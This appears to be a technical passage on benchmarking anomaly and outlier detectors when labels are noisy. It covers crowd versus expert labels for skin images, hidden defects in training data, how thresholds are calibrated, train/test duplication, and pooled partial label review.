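With a base rate of 0.037, all five are far better than random at the top of the list. The written conclusion about CleanPatrick is that the classical detectors have higher precision when reviewers can check only a limited number of images. In the table, this holds for a budget of 1,000 images, where Isolation Forest finds 181 off-topic images and SelfClean finds 131. But for a budget of 100, SelfClean finds 52 and Isolation Forest finds 39, and at 500 they are about even. Isolation Forest has the higher AUROC because it ranks the remaining off-topic images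 better.

SelfClean's lead at 100 is fairly uncertain, since its 95% interval (0.42 to 0.62) overlaps with Isolation Forest's (0.30 to 0.49). Still, the case for SelfClean is stronger for a hospital that can pay someone to look at 100 images than for one that can pay for 1,000.

The results also show why planted errors are a poor substitute for real ones. When Gröger and colleagues earlier tested SelfClean by adding unsuitable images to three collections, it beat HBOS and ECOD in all six tests. On blurred copies of ordinary photographs, SelfClean had an AUROC of 1.00 and HBOS had 0.02, which means HBOS ranked almost every blurred image as more normal than the sharp ones. But on the real off-topic images in CleanPatrick, HBOS had a higher AUROC than SelfClean. Each planted test contained one kind of problem, whereas the real images range from diagrams to close-ups that still look a lot like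 skin.

### Why wrong diagnoses are harder to find

SelfClean looks for wrong labels by comparing each image's distance d₁ to the nearest image with the same label against its distance d₂ to the nearest image with a different label.

score = d₂² / (d₁² + d₂²)

Low scores are suspicious. If the nearest image with the same diagnosis is at distance 0.3 and the nearest with another diagnosis is at 0.1, the score is 0.01/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.1.

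On CleanPatrick's wrong-diagnosis labels, SelfClean had the best AUROC, but it was only 0.58, and its AP was 0.39 against a base rate of 0.32. No method had a P@100 above 0.35, so someone reviewing the 100 top-ranked images would have found about as many wrong diagnoses in 100 random ones.

The doubtful labels explain part of this, but SelfClean did no better on the experts' own answers, with an AUROC of 0.56. Skin diseases can look very similar, and Gröger and colleagues found that the method gets worse as the classes become finer. Near duplicates, which CleanPatrick reports among 21% of the images, may also hide errors. If an atlas printed the same photograph twice with the same wrong diagnosis, each copy has a nearly identical neighbour with the same label, so d₁ is close to zero and the score is close to 1.

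SelfClean can also run without human reviewers, by treating images with improbably low scores as errors. In this mode it estimated that fewer than 1% of Fitzpatrick17k's images were off-topic and fewer than 1% had wrong labels. The off-topic estimate is well below CleanPatrick's 4%, and the wrong-label estimate is below both the crowd's 32% and the 8% in the experts' sample. A low count from an automatic search is therefore weak evidence that a collection is clean.

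### A stricter rule

Mostly the same researchers had taken a more cautious approach in an earlier audit. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) checked six smaller collections of skin images, 10,965 in total. SelfClean ranked the images, and three experts worked down each list until they had answered no 58 times in a row.

The rule uses 58 because, if 5% of the remaining images had a problem, the chance of 58 clean ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. The rule saves a great deal of work, but it can easily stop before the last error. If 1% of the remaining images have a problem, the chance of 58 clean ones in a row is 56%.

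An image counted as a problem only if all three experts judged it to be one. This requirement made a clear difference to the totals across the six collections.

| Problem | Found by majority vote | Found by unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images | 33 | 12 |
| Near-duplicate pairs | 249 | 228 |
| Wrong labels | 93 | 19 |

Requiring unanimous votes made little difference for near duplicates, which are easy to see, but it cut the number of apparent label errors by four-fifths. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and each of three experts independently flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. A majority vote flags about 19 wrong labels and seven right ones, while a unanimous vote flags about 15 wrong labels and almost no right ones. Unanimity is the better rule for deciding what to delete, but it will usually underestimate the number of errors.

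Gröger and colleagues deleted the irrelevant images and one image from each duplicate pair, but they left the wrong labels alone and only reported how common they were. One reason was that the experts saw only the top of SelfClean's list, so correcting the labels they rejected would have unfairly favoured models similar to SelfClean. The other reason was that some labels came from biopsies, which no expert should overrule from a photograph. For example, a melanoma without the usual dark pigment may look mislabelled even when its label is right.

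Even this limited cleaning can affect a comparison. The audit removed nine of the 656 images in DDI. This lowered the AUROC of DeepDerm, a program for detecting skin cancer, by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.9. A second program's AUROC rose by 0.1 point, a change that chance could easily explain.

CleanPatrick avoids the fairness problem for off-topic images and diagnoses because workers judged every image, regardless of SelfClean's output. The problem arises for near duplicates, since nobody could check all 137 million pairs. The candidate pairs came from a network trained in a similar way to SelfClean's. To look for duplicates that this network had missed, experts checked 450 pairs that three other methods rated as similar. They found no duplicates among the 300 pairs from two methods that compare the images more directly, but 26 among the 150 from a different neural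 network. Adding the 450 pairs hardly changed SelfClean's score. Anyone who uses a detector to choose what people check could run the same test with a competing detector's suggestions.

### How many votes to collect

More votes help most with items on which people disagree and add very little on obvious ones. DiagnosUs sensibly assigned extra workers to the disputed items, so the number of votes per item varies. For the diagnosis question, 98% of images have at least five votes, but only 39% have at least ten.

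However, the images with many votes are unusually difficult. SelfClean's AUROC for wrong diagnoses was 0.58 on all images and 0.53 on those with at least ten votes. Restricting a benchmark to the labels with the most votes can therefore make it harder without making it more accurate. Researchers who want to measure how much extra votes improve their labels should also collect them for a random sample of images.

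Extra votes also can't correct a mistake that most voters share. With ten votes per image, the crowd's diagnoses still differed greatly from the experts', and there is little reason to think 20 votes would have brought them into agreement.

### Whom to ask

Whether laypeople can stand in for experts depends on what they are asked to judge. In the 2023 audit, three laypeople repeated the experts' work on three of the collections. They did about as well as the experts on near duplicates in the one collection that had enough of them for a fair test. On irrelevant images, their results were similar to the experts' in two of the three collections. On wrong labels, the experts agreed with each other more than the laypeople did. Gröger and colleagues treat these results as hints because only three laypeople took part.

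A crowd is therefore a reasonable choice for judging whether an image shows skin at all. For a diagnosis, the same money would be better spent on fewer images and more qualified readers, with biopsy results where they exist. A trial in which both groups judge the same 100 images would show whether the crowd is good enough before anyone pays for half a million votes.

The question needs to be as precise as the benchmark's written definition, whoever answers it. Experts in the 2023 audit had to call an image irrelevant if it was "not a valid input for the task at hand", a criterion that doesn't settle whether a blurred photograph counts.

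### Whether to keep soft labels

Keeping the probabilities as soft labels preserves uncertainty that a cutoff would discard. If a detector's top three images were the three in the vote table, its P@3 would be 0.67 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.33 with a cutoff of 0.77. Averaging the three probabilities requires no cutoff and gives an expected P@3 of 0.63.

A soft label can be either the share of people who said yes or a model's confidence about which answer is right. Suppose all workers have the same known ability and 60% of them say yes. With ten votes, CleanPatrick's model would give a probability of about 0.75, just below its cutoff. With 100 votes split the same way, it would give 0.98. The share of votes is the better guide for finding ambiguous items, because the model's confidence rises with the number of votes even when people are just as divided.

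A model's probabilities also need checking against a better reference before they are used in a score. In CleanPatrick, most diagnoses with a probability above 0.77 seem to lack expert support, so averaging those probabilities would greatly exaggerate a detector's precision. Instead of setting a cutoff, one could use the expert sample to replace each image's probability with the share of expert "yes" answers in its bin, smoothed so that it never falls as the crowd's probability rises. Ushio and colleagues use a similar correction for distorted soft labels. With 20 images per bin, each share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the corrected labels would still be rough for individual images. Their average should be much closer to the experts' view.

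A benchmark's makers should publish the individual votes, with an anonymous code for each worker, whichever form the benchmark uses for scoring. Anyone who finds CleanPatrick's count of 5,346 wrong diagnoses implausible can then apply a different model or a stricter cutoff to its votes without collecting the judgements again.

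## Hidden outliers in training data and the choice of threshold

Hidden outliers in the training data can harm a detector even when the test labels are correct. One-class detectors learn what is normal from items labelled clean, so they treat a hidden outlier among those items as normal. Hidden outliers can also shift the threshold, the score above which a factory rejects a part or a hospital calls a patient back.

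### How hidden outliers affect different detectors

Suppose a factory measures the width of each part, and the training set contains four good parts of 9.8, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3 mm. A nearest-neighbour detector stores these widths and scores a new part by its distance to the closest one. A good part of 10.5 mm scores 0.2, and a defective part of 13.0 mm scores 2.7. If the training set also contains a defective part of 12.9 mm, the 13.0 mm part scores only 0.1 and ranks below the good one. A defective part of 7.0 mm still scores 2.8, because the stored defect lowers the scores only of parts with similar widths.

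Averaging over several neighbours gives some protection against hidden outliers. With the two nearest neighbours, the defective 13.0 mm part scores 1.4 and the good part 0.3, so the defective part again ranks higher. But a second hidden outlier, at 13.1 mm, would bring its score back down to 0.1.

PatchCore, a widely used industrial detector, compares image patches with their nearest neighbours in a memory of training patches. To save space, it keeps only a small share of the training patches, repeatedly adding one that lies far from those it already has. Defects are rare and look different, so this rule tends to pick them. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, added defective images until they made up 5% of the training set, then kept 1% of the patches. Defect patches were 16 to 41 times as common in the memory as among all the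 patches, depending on the dataset and the image features. At a factor of 41, the memory holds 41% of all defect patches. Random selection kept their share about the same.

A density model describes where clean items usually fall, for instance with a mean and a standard deviation. The four good parts have a mean of 10.05 mm and a standard deviation of 0.21, which puts both defective parts more than 14 standard deviations away. Adding the 12.9 mm part raises the mean to 10.62 and the standard deviation to 1.29. The 13.0 mm part is then 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, and the 7.0 mm part is 2.8 away. Both still rank above the good part, but a threshold of three standard deviations no longer catches either of them.

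A reconstruction network whose training scans include lesions learns to reproduce them as well, so the rebuilding error that should reveal a lesion shrinks.

### Older experiments on medical images

Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI Using Deep Learning*, with a reconstruction network and 600 healthy brain scans. They added increasing numbers of tumour scans to the training set and tested on 320 healthy scans and 160 other tumour scans.

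| Unhealthy scans in the training set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| none | 0.935 |
| about 3% | 0.889 |
| about 6% | 0.835 |
| about 12% | 0.804 |

Adding fewer than 20 tumour scans to the training data lowered the AUROC by almost five points. The rebuilt images support the explanation that the network learned to reproduce tumours, since the network trained with 12% unhealthy scans reproduced tumours that the network trained without them did not. However, the tumour scans all came from one dataset and the healthy scans from two others. The network may also have learned to reproduce the look of the tumour dataset, which would account for part of the fall.

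The results for chest X-rays were less alarming. In *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used three X-ray collections to train five detectors on sets that were between 50% and 100% disease-free. CutPaste, which learns by spotting patches pasted into images, got much worse as the disease-free share fell. PANDA and M-KD, which rely on features from pretrained networks, performed about as well throughout, and M-KD sometimes improved. SimSID, the group's own detector, stayed above 0.80 on the ZhangLab collection.

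Xiang and colleagues call SimSID robust, but its AUROC with clean training data was 0.911, so a score just above 0.80 would still be a drop of about ten points. PANDA's score also had less room to fall, because it started at 0.657 on the same collection. Xiang and colleagues suggest that SimSID is robust because it works on small patches, most of which look normal even in an image of a sick patient.

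Han and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels in ADBench address a different problem. Flipping labels affects detectors that learn from them, but an unsupervised detector given the same items produces the same scores regardless of their labels.

### Recent results on tables

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on 47 of ADBench's datasets, once with only clean items and once with outliers left in at each dataset's natural rate.

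| Detector | Mean AUROC, clean training | Mean AUROC, outliers left in |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares an item's density with its neighbours' | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| ECOD | 0.742 | 0.739 |

The nearest-neighbour detector is the best of the four when the training data is clean, but Isolation Forest overtakes it when outliers remain. The differences between the columns aren't due only to contamination, because the test sets also differ. The test set in the clean setting includes every outlier, while the other includes only the outliers that weren't used in training.

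Some results are also far from the average. In http, a dataset of network connections, only 0.4% of the items are outliers, or about 27 of the 7,000 training items. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.016, so it ranked almost every outlier below almost every clean item. Isolation Forest scored 1.00. The nearest-neighbour detector probably failed because the outliers are nearly identical to each other, so each one in the test set has very close neighbours in the training set. Even a low contamination rate can therefore make a detector fail when the outliers resemble each other.

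### Why results on factory images disagree

Two studies planted defects in the training images of MVTec AD at similar rates and got very different results for PatchCore and PaDiM, a density model that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features at each position in the image.

| Study | Defective training images | PatchCore AUROC | PaDiM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Suganuma and Okatani (2023), in *That's BAD* | 23% | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.95 |
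| Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

PaDiM's performance barely drops in one study and is no better than chance in the other. Much of this difference could come from the choice of images. Zhang and colleagues merged the training and test images and scored the whole mixture, so both the good and the defective images had been in the training data. Das and Bhuyan added random noise to defective test images and planted the results in the training data. If the originals remained in the test set, the defective test images have near-copies in the training data but the good ones don't.

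Suppose a test set has 100 defective images, and someone copies 40 of them into the training set. A nearest-neighbour detector that stores every training patch gives those 40 a score of zero, below every good test image. Its AUROC is then at most 0.60, even if it ranks the other 60 above every good image.

*SoftPatch* (2024) compared both designs. PatchCore's AUROC for locating defective pixels fell by at most 3.7% when the planted images were removed from the test set, and by up to 40% when they were also in the test set.

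*SoftPatch+* (2024) defends keeping the planted images in the test set. It argues that current datasets contain too few similar defects, so separating the planted and test images makes the experiment less realistic. This is a fair point about factories, where a worn tool can leave the same scratch on hundreds of parts. But a photograph and its near-copy are much more alike than photographs of two different scratched parts. A better design would plant some photographs of a defect type and test on photographs of other parts with the same defect.

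The effect of contamination also depends on the benchmark. In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Dinomaly, a recent detector that learns to reconstruct image features. On MVTec AD, where they left the images planted in the training set in the test set as well, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.952 with 10% defective training images and to 0.874 with 40%. Their ablation study gives 0.964 and 0.905 for the same baseline, so the size of the drop is uncertain by a few points. The drops were smaller on Real-IAD, a larger industrial collection with its own contamination protocol.

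| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Drop from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 0.046 |
| SoftPatch | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.033 |
| PatchCore | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.881 | 0.032 |
| UniAD | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.801 | 0.053 |

Dinomaly leads with clean training data, SoftPatch is slightly ahead at 20% contamination, and both SoftPatch and PatchCore are ahead of Dinomaly at 40%. The gaps at 40% are too small to say which of the three is best, but anyone who chose Dinomaly for its lead on clean data would not benefit from that lead on a badly contaminated training set.

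### Filtering the training set

One remedy is to remove suspicious images before training. Chae and colleagues scored each training image by how well patches from other images could reproduce its own, and kept the half that scored best. This removed nearly every defect patch from the memory. AP for locating defects rose by 0.4 to 4.3 points on average, depending on the dataset and the features, but it improved in only 89 of 162 comparisons on single product categories.

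Keeping 80% of the images worked better than keeping 50% in all 12 of their overall comparisons, even though the memory then usually held slightly more defect patches. Increasing the number of good images didn't reproduce the gain. Which good images remain may matter more than how many, because a filter is most likely to discard the ones showing unusual but flawless parts.

Behrendt and colleagues' filter made this kind of mistake. During training, their network dropped scans that it reconstructed badly, which improved or maintained the AUROC, but it dropped more healthy scans than unhealthy ones. Filters also do worse when the hidden outliers are alike, because each one then looks less exceptional. *BAAF* (2026) found that its filter was less effective when most of the planted defects in each category were of one type, though the AUROC was still 0.978.

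Safarov and colleagues' filter kept Dinomaly's AUROC on MVTec AD at 0.992 when 40% of the training images were defective, though it lost 0.3 points on clean data. But Baitieva and colleagues dropped InReaCh, a detector designed to reject anomalous training images, from most of their benchmark after it gave weak results with noisy labels. It therefore seems unwise to trust an automatic filter that nobody has tested on similar data. Safarov and colleagues also use their scores to decide which training images a person should inspect first, so that good images aren't thrown away unseen.

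### A test of sensitivity to contamination

A benchmark's makers can measure the effect of hidden outliers on each detector directly:

- Set aside a pool of confirmed outliers for planting. Keep these, and any other images of the same part or patient, out of the test set.
- Train every detector with 0%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% planted outliers. Replace clean items instead of adding to them, so that the training set stays the same size.
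- Use the same test set at every rate, with the best available labels.
- Repeat each rate with several random draws, once with planted outliers of many kinds and once with a single kind.
- Report each detector's AUROC and P@N at 0%, and the drop at every other rate.

The 0% condition may already contain hidden outliers, so reviewers should first check the training items that look most unusual. If 2% of the items in that condition are outliers mislabelled as normal, the measured drop in performance leaves out the harm they have already done.

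Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on clean data and loses 0.06 at 3%, while detector B starts at 0.93 and loses 0.01. A is the better choice for a training set that experts have checked, and B for one that nobody has looked at. (The planted outliers serve here only to contaminate the training data. Using them as a substitute for test labels is a separate technique.)

### Visible defects labelled "good" in MVTec AD

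AUROC can be computed without a threshold, but a detector on a production line needs one. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, object to the common practice of choosing the threshold using the test labels, partly because some of those labels are wrong. They show three test images from MVTec AD that are labeled "good" despite visible defects: a carpet with a loose thread, a hazelnut with a cracked shell and a zipper with misaligned teeth.

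The study gives these three images as examples of hidden outliers and doesn't report an error rate. Even three could matter, because the best scores on this benchmark are so close to 1. MVTec AD has about 31 good test images per category. If one of them is a hidden outlier that scores like a typical labelled defect, a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of only 0.984 in that category. One hidden outlier in each of three categories lowers the average over all 15 to 0.997, yet Baitieva and colleagues mention published scores above 0.999. A detector can reach 0.999 on these labels only if it ranks the three defective images below roughly 84% of the labelled defects. The three defects may be fainter than most, or researchers may have selected detectors that happen to agree with the wrong labels. Checking all 467 good test images would be a small job and would show how many are mislabelled.

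### Thresholds from test labels or training scores

Cools and colleagues compared two ways of setting the threshold on MVTec AD. One uses the test labels to find the threshold that best separates good from defective images. The other uses only the scores of good training images. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of those scores and sets the threshold at the curve's 97.5th percentile, so about 2.5% of good images should score above it. They applied both methods to Dinomaly and to their own variant of it, which also reconstructs the image.

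| Detector | Threshold set on | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | test labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Their variant | test labels | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Dinomaly | training scores | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Their variant | training scores | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Recall is the share of defective images that the detector catches, and F1 combines recall with precision. Dinomaly's accuracy of 0.79 is only slightly better than the 0.73 it would get by rejecting every image, since 73% of the test images are defective. If the figures cover all test images together, Dinomaly with the training-based threshold rejected about three-quarters of the good images instead of the intended 2.5%. The variant rejected about 13%, which is still five times the target.

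The main cause seems to be that detectors give lower scores to images they have trained on. The effect is clearest in PatchCore, whose memory consists of patches from the training images. A threshold based on those images' scores is too low for new images. The remedy is to set the threshold using good images that the detector hasn't seen. Cools and colleagues did this for their own variant, training on 75% of the good images and reserving 25% for the threshold.

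They also ran two experiments to show that thresholds based on test labels are fragile. In one, they set the threshold with only some of the defective test images and applied it to all of them. With 10% of the defects available, the threshold missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. In the other, they withheld entire defect types. Leaving out one type of bottle defect caused five misses, and leaving out two related types of surface damage on tiles caused 28 misses out of 30. They describe these thresholds as maximising AUROC, which can't be right because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Presumably the thresholds are the best points on the ROC curve.

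These experiments show that a threshold can miss defects that weren't used to choose it. They don't measure how many defects are missed because of wrong labels, since the label errors stay the same throughout. Measuring that would require correcting the labels, choosing the threshold again, and counting how many more defects the new threshold catches.

Whether a hidden outlier changes the threshold can depend on the rule for choosing it. Suppose a category has 83 labelled defects and 31 images labelled good, one of which is a hidden outlier with a score of 0.6. The other 30 score below 0.3, and 20 of the labelled defects score between 0.3 and 0.6. The most accurate threshold is 0.3, with or without the wrong label, because raising it past 0.6 would remove one apparent false alarm but add 20 misses. A rule that allows no false alarms would still raise the threshold past 0.6 and miss those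 20 defects. So Cools and colleagues' claim that test-based thresholds adapt to label errors is plausible for strict rules but much weaker for rules that maximise accuracy.

Baitieva and colleagues criticise the related practice of stopping training at whatever point gives the best test score. This can also inflate AUROC, which the choice of threshold does not affect.

### How many clean images a threshold needs

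Hidden outliers can also raise a threshold set on supposedly clean images. Suppose a factory holds back 200 images labelled good and sets the threshold so that five of them (2.5%) score above it. If two of the 200 are hidden outliers and they score highest, only three good images exceed the threshold, so it is slightly too high. If eight are hidden outliers and they score highest, the threshold falls among the defects' scores and the detector misses three of them. A percentile threshold is therefore reasonably safe only when the share of hidden outliers is well below the intended false-alarm rate.

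The number of images also limits how low a false-alarm rate anyone can promise. The most cautious choice is to use the highest of n clean scores as the threshold. If the images are independent and resemble future ones, then

chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds f = (1 − f)ⁿ

With 150 images, this chance is 5% for a rate of 2% and 22% for a rate of 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 images. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) also notes that 150 normal images are too few for that guarantee. It adds that images from the same batch or part don't count as independent, and that a change in lighting or equipment may require a new threshold.

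In MVTec AD, holding out a quarter of the training images for calibration gives about 60 per category. Even if the threshold is the highest of 60 scores, there is a 22% chance that more than 2.5% of good images will exceed it. This threshold is also the most exposed to label errors, because a single hidden outlier can set it. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the detector could miss many defects. Someone should therefore look at the highest-scoring calibration images before fixing the threshold.

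### Copies shared by training and test data

A detector can also get the wrong score because the same item appears in both the training and test sets. Bershtman and Cohen found this problem in ADBench's official program. For any dataset with fewer than 1,000 items, the program draws items at random, with repetition, until it has 1,000. It then splits them into training and test sets, so copies of one item can end up in both.

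This affects 12 of the 47 datasets they examined. When outliers stay in the training set, an average of 88.5% of the test items in these 12 datasets have an identical copy there. The problem is worst in the smallest datasets. If 700 of the 1,000 draws go into the training set, the chance that a particular item is among them is

1 − (1 − 1/n)⁷⁰⁰

where n is the original number of items. This is almost 100% for Hepatitis, which has 80 patients, and about 60% for Pima, which has 768. Bershtman and Cohen measured 100% and 58%.

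When the training set contains only clean items, test outliers can't have copies in it, but 91.5% of the clean test items do. A nearest-neighbour detector gives those clean items a distance of zero, which makes it look better than it is. When outliers stay in the training set, many test outliers have copies too, so the effect is harder to predict. In either case, scores from the official program on these 12 datasets are unreliable for comparing detectors. Bershtman and Cohen reran the datasets at their original sizes.

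Evaluators can check another benchmark by searching for test items that exactly match a training item, then looking at the closest remaining pairs by eye, since a resized photograph won't match exactly. They should report the share of test items with a copy in the training data and score the detectors again without those items. For medical images, all scans of one patient should go on the same side of the split, because two X-rays taken a day apart can be almost as similar as copies.

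## Comparing detectors when only some labels can be checked

Checking every label in a benchmark is often impractical, but reviewers can compare two detectors on P@N by checking only the items that appear on one top-N list and not the other. Items on both lists add equally to both scores, so their labels don't affect the difference.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Suppose detectors A and B each list their 50 highest-scored images, and 35 images are on both lists. That leaves 15 images that only A lists and 15 that only B lists.

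| | Outliers among A's 15 | Outliers among B's 15 | Difference in P@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 5 | 9 | B leads by 4/50, or 0.08 |
| After review | 12 | 8 | A leads by 4/50, or 0.08 |

If S of the 35 shared images are outliers, the true P@50 scores of A and B are (S + 12)/50 and (S + 8)/50, and S cancels in the difference. Ranking the two detectors therefore takes 30 checks, while reviewing both lists in full would take 65. However, these 30 checks don't determine the scores themselves. Without knowing S, A's true P@50 could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.94.

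Reviewers should again work without knowing an image's old label or which detector listed it. Mixing in ten of the shared images adds little work and gives a rough estimate of S.

Checking only the images labelled clean can distort the comparison, even though label errors are common among a good detector's apparent false alarms. Suppose that 8 of A's 10 images labelled clean and 2 of B's 6 are hidden outliers, while 1 of A's 5 images labelled outlier and 3 of B's 9 are false outliers. These numbers give the totals of 12 and 8 in the table. A reviewer who checked only the clean labels would miss the false outliers and count 13 for A and 11 for B, which would reduce A's lead from 0.08 to 0.04.

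With three or more detectors, reviewers can skip the images on every list and check the rest. This doesn't work for AUROC, which depends on every label in the test set.

### How many wrong labels would change the result

A researcher can work out how fragile a lead is without a review. Among the images that only one detector lists, B has four more outliers than A on the old labels. Each change to one of those labels changes the difference by one, so four changes against B would produce a tie and five would put A ahead. Nineteen labels could change against B: the nine outlier labels on B's images and the ten clean labels on A's.

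The chance of four changes depends on the error rates. In the earlier audit example, 20% of the outlier labels and 2% of the clean labels were wrong. If the same rates hold here, the chance that errors erase or reverse B's lead is about 5%. But the 2% is an average over all images labelled clean, and in that example 37.5% of the highest-scored ones were hidden outliers. With 37.5% in place of 2%, the chance rises to roughly 30%. The error rate near the top of the ranking is therefore the one to use, even though it comes from a smaller sample.

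The same count applies after the review. A now leads by four, so if reviewers were unsure about five images and all five would count against A, the order of the detectors could still change.

### What a bootstrap interval covers

Papers often put a bootstrap interval beside a score. To compute one for the difference in P@50 between two detectors on a test set of 1,000 images, a researcher draws 1,000 images at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes the difference on that draw and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both detectors need to be scored on the same draws, so that the images they share affect both scores together and the interval is narrower.

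This measures how much the result depends on which images happened to be in the test set. It can't measure label error, because a wrong label stays wrong in every draw. In the example, the interval on the old labels would run from about −0.02 to 0.18 in B's favour. After the review, it would cover about the same range in A's favour. If the benchmark were ten times as large, with longer lists in the same proportions, the interval on the old labels would shrink to about 0.05 to 0.11, which excludes zero but still favours B, the worse detector.

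For wrong diagnoses in the skin image benchmark, *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrow interval, from 0.471 to 0.490, for Confident Learning's AUROC on the crowd's labels. The interval is calculated as if those labels were correct, so it can't account for the 0.55 that Confident Learning scored on the experts' answers.

To include label error, the researcher can also redraw the labels in each round, changing each unreviewed label with the probability of error that an audit found for labels of its kind. The resulting interval is wider and reflects the uncertainty better, but it still depends on the assumption that the errors don't favour one of the detectors.

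An interval for one dataset also doesn't show whether a detector's lead would hold on another. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) compared seven detectors on 690 datasets and found that almost every competitive detector came first under some choice of datasets, settings and measure. The choice of datasets and the detectors' settings affected the ranking much more than the measure and the random seed did. The paper recommends using at least 200 datasets, which few image or medical benchmarks could supply.

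### Pooling and its bias against later detectors

Search engine researchers have long worked with partly checked data. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts that in the first test collections, people judged every document for every query. Once collections became too large for this, organisers turned to pooling, in which they merge the top-ranked documents from all the competing systems into a pool, ask people to judge only the pool, and treat every other document as irrelevant. This is reasonable if the systems are good and varied enough that the pool contains most of the relevant documents.

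For outlier detectors, the pool would be all the items on any detector's top-N list. If the reviewers label these items correctly, P@N is exact for every detector that contributed a list. A detector added later may have unreviewed items in its top N, so its P@N may not be exact.

Suppose detector C is new, and only 30 of its top 50 images are in the pool. Reviewers found that 24 of those 30 are outliers, and 16 of the 20 unchecked images are outliers too. C's true P@50 is therefore 40/50, or 0.80. Treating unchecked images as clean lowers it to 24/50, or 0.48, which ranks C below an older detector that scores 0.70. This drop tends to be larger when C differs more from the older detectors.

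The same bias arises in an outlier benchmark where reviewers correct only the labels that existing detectors flagged.

Researchers usually test for this bias by treating an existing system as if it were new. They remove the relevant documents that only this system contributed to the pool and measure how far its score falls. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), which uses language models as judges, ran this test for six families of search models on four datasets. It measured the scores with nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 1.

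| Dataset | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ | 0 | 0.008 |

The bias was negligible on NQ, where the families tended to find the same documents. Judging the new documents whenever a model joined the comparison removed all 19 swaps. Doing the same for detector C would take 20 more checks. The benchmark's makers can make this easier by publishing the list of checked items and the reviewers' instructions.

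### Scoring a list with unchecked items

Sometimes nobody can do the extra checks. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three ways to score a ranked list when some items are unchecked, and warns that all have drawbacks. Suppose a detector ranks six items in this order: unchecked, outlier, unchecked, clean, outlier, clean.

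| Treatment of the two unchecked items | AP |
|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 0.45 |
| Remove them from the ranking | 0.83 |
| Try every possibility and report the range | 0.45 to 0.95 |

Counting unchecked items as clean penalises unusual detectors. Removing them can give too high a score to a bad detector that lists many clean items nobody has checked. The range of possible scores always contains the true score, but it may be too wide to show which detector is better. For example, detector C's P@50 is between 0.48 and 0.88, so it could be better or worse than the older detector, which scores 0.70.

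Researchers have also designed measures for incomplete judgements. In 2004, Buckley and Voorhees, in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, showed that the standard measures are not robust when many judgements are missing, and introduced one called bpref that holds up better. It ignores unchecked items and works much like AUROC at the top of the list. If people have confirmed R outliers, then

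bpref = share of correctly ordered pairs, each made of one of the R outliers and one of the R highest-ranked items confirmed as clean

In the six-item ranking, R is 2 and there are four pairs. The detector orders three of them correctly, so bpref is 0.75.

Measures like bpref work best when the checked items are a fair sample. Results can still be biased when the items come from other detectors' lists. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, instead automatically expanded a biased set of judgements into a less biased one. This gave more accurate evaluations than bpref and similar approaches, especially when the judgements were numerous but strongly disadvantaged some systems. The method is riskier for outlier detection, because the program that fills in the missing labels is in effect another detector, and the benchmark would favour detectors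 that resemble it.

### Estimating recall from a weighted sample

Reviewing lists can't show what share of all the outliers a detector found, known as its recall. That requires an estimate of how many outliers are on nobody's list, which a random sample of the remaining items can supply, as in the label audit:

estimated number of outliers = sum, over all outliers found by reviewers, of 1 / (the item's chance of being selected for review)

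Suppose lists A and B come from a test set of 1,000 images, and reviewers have checked all 65 images on the two lists. They found 48 outliers: 28 on both lists, 12 only on A and 8 only on B. Each counts once because every listed image was certain to be checked. Reviewers then check a random 187 of the other 935 images and find three more outliers. Each of these counts as five because only one in five of the unlisted images was checked, so the estimated total is 48 + 15 = 63 outliers.

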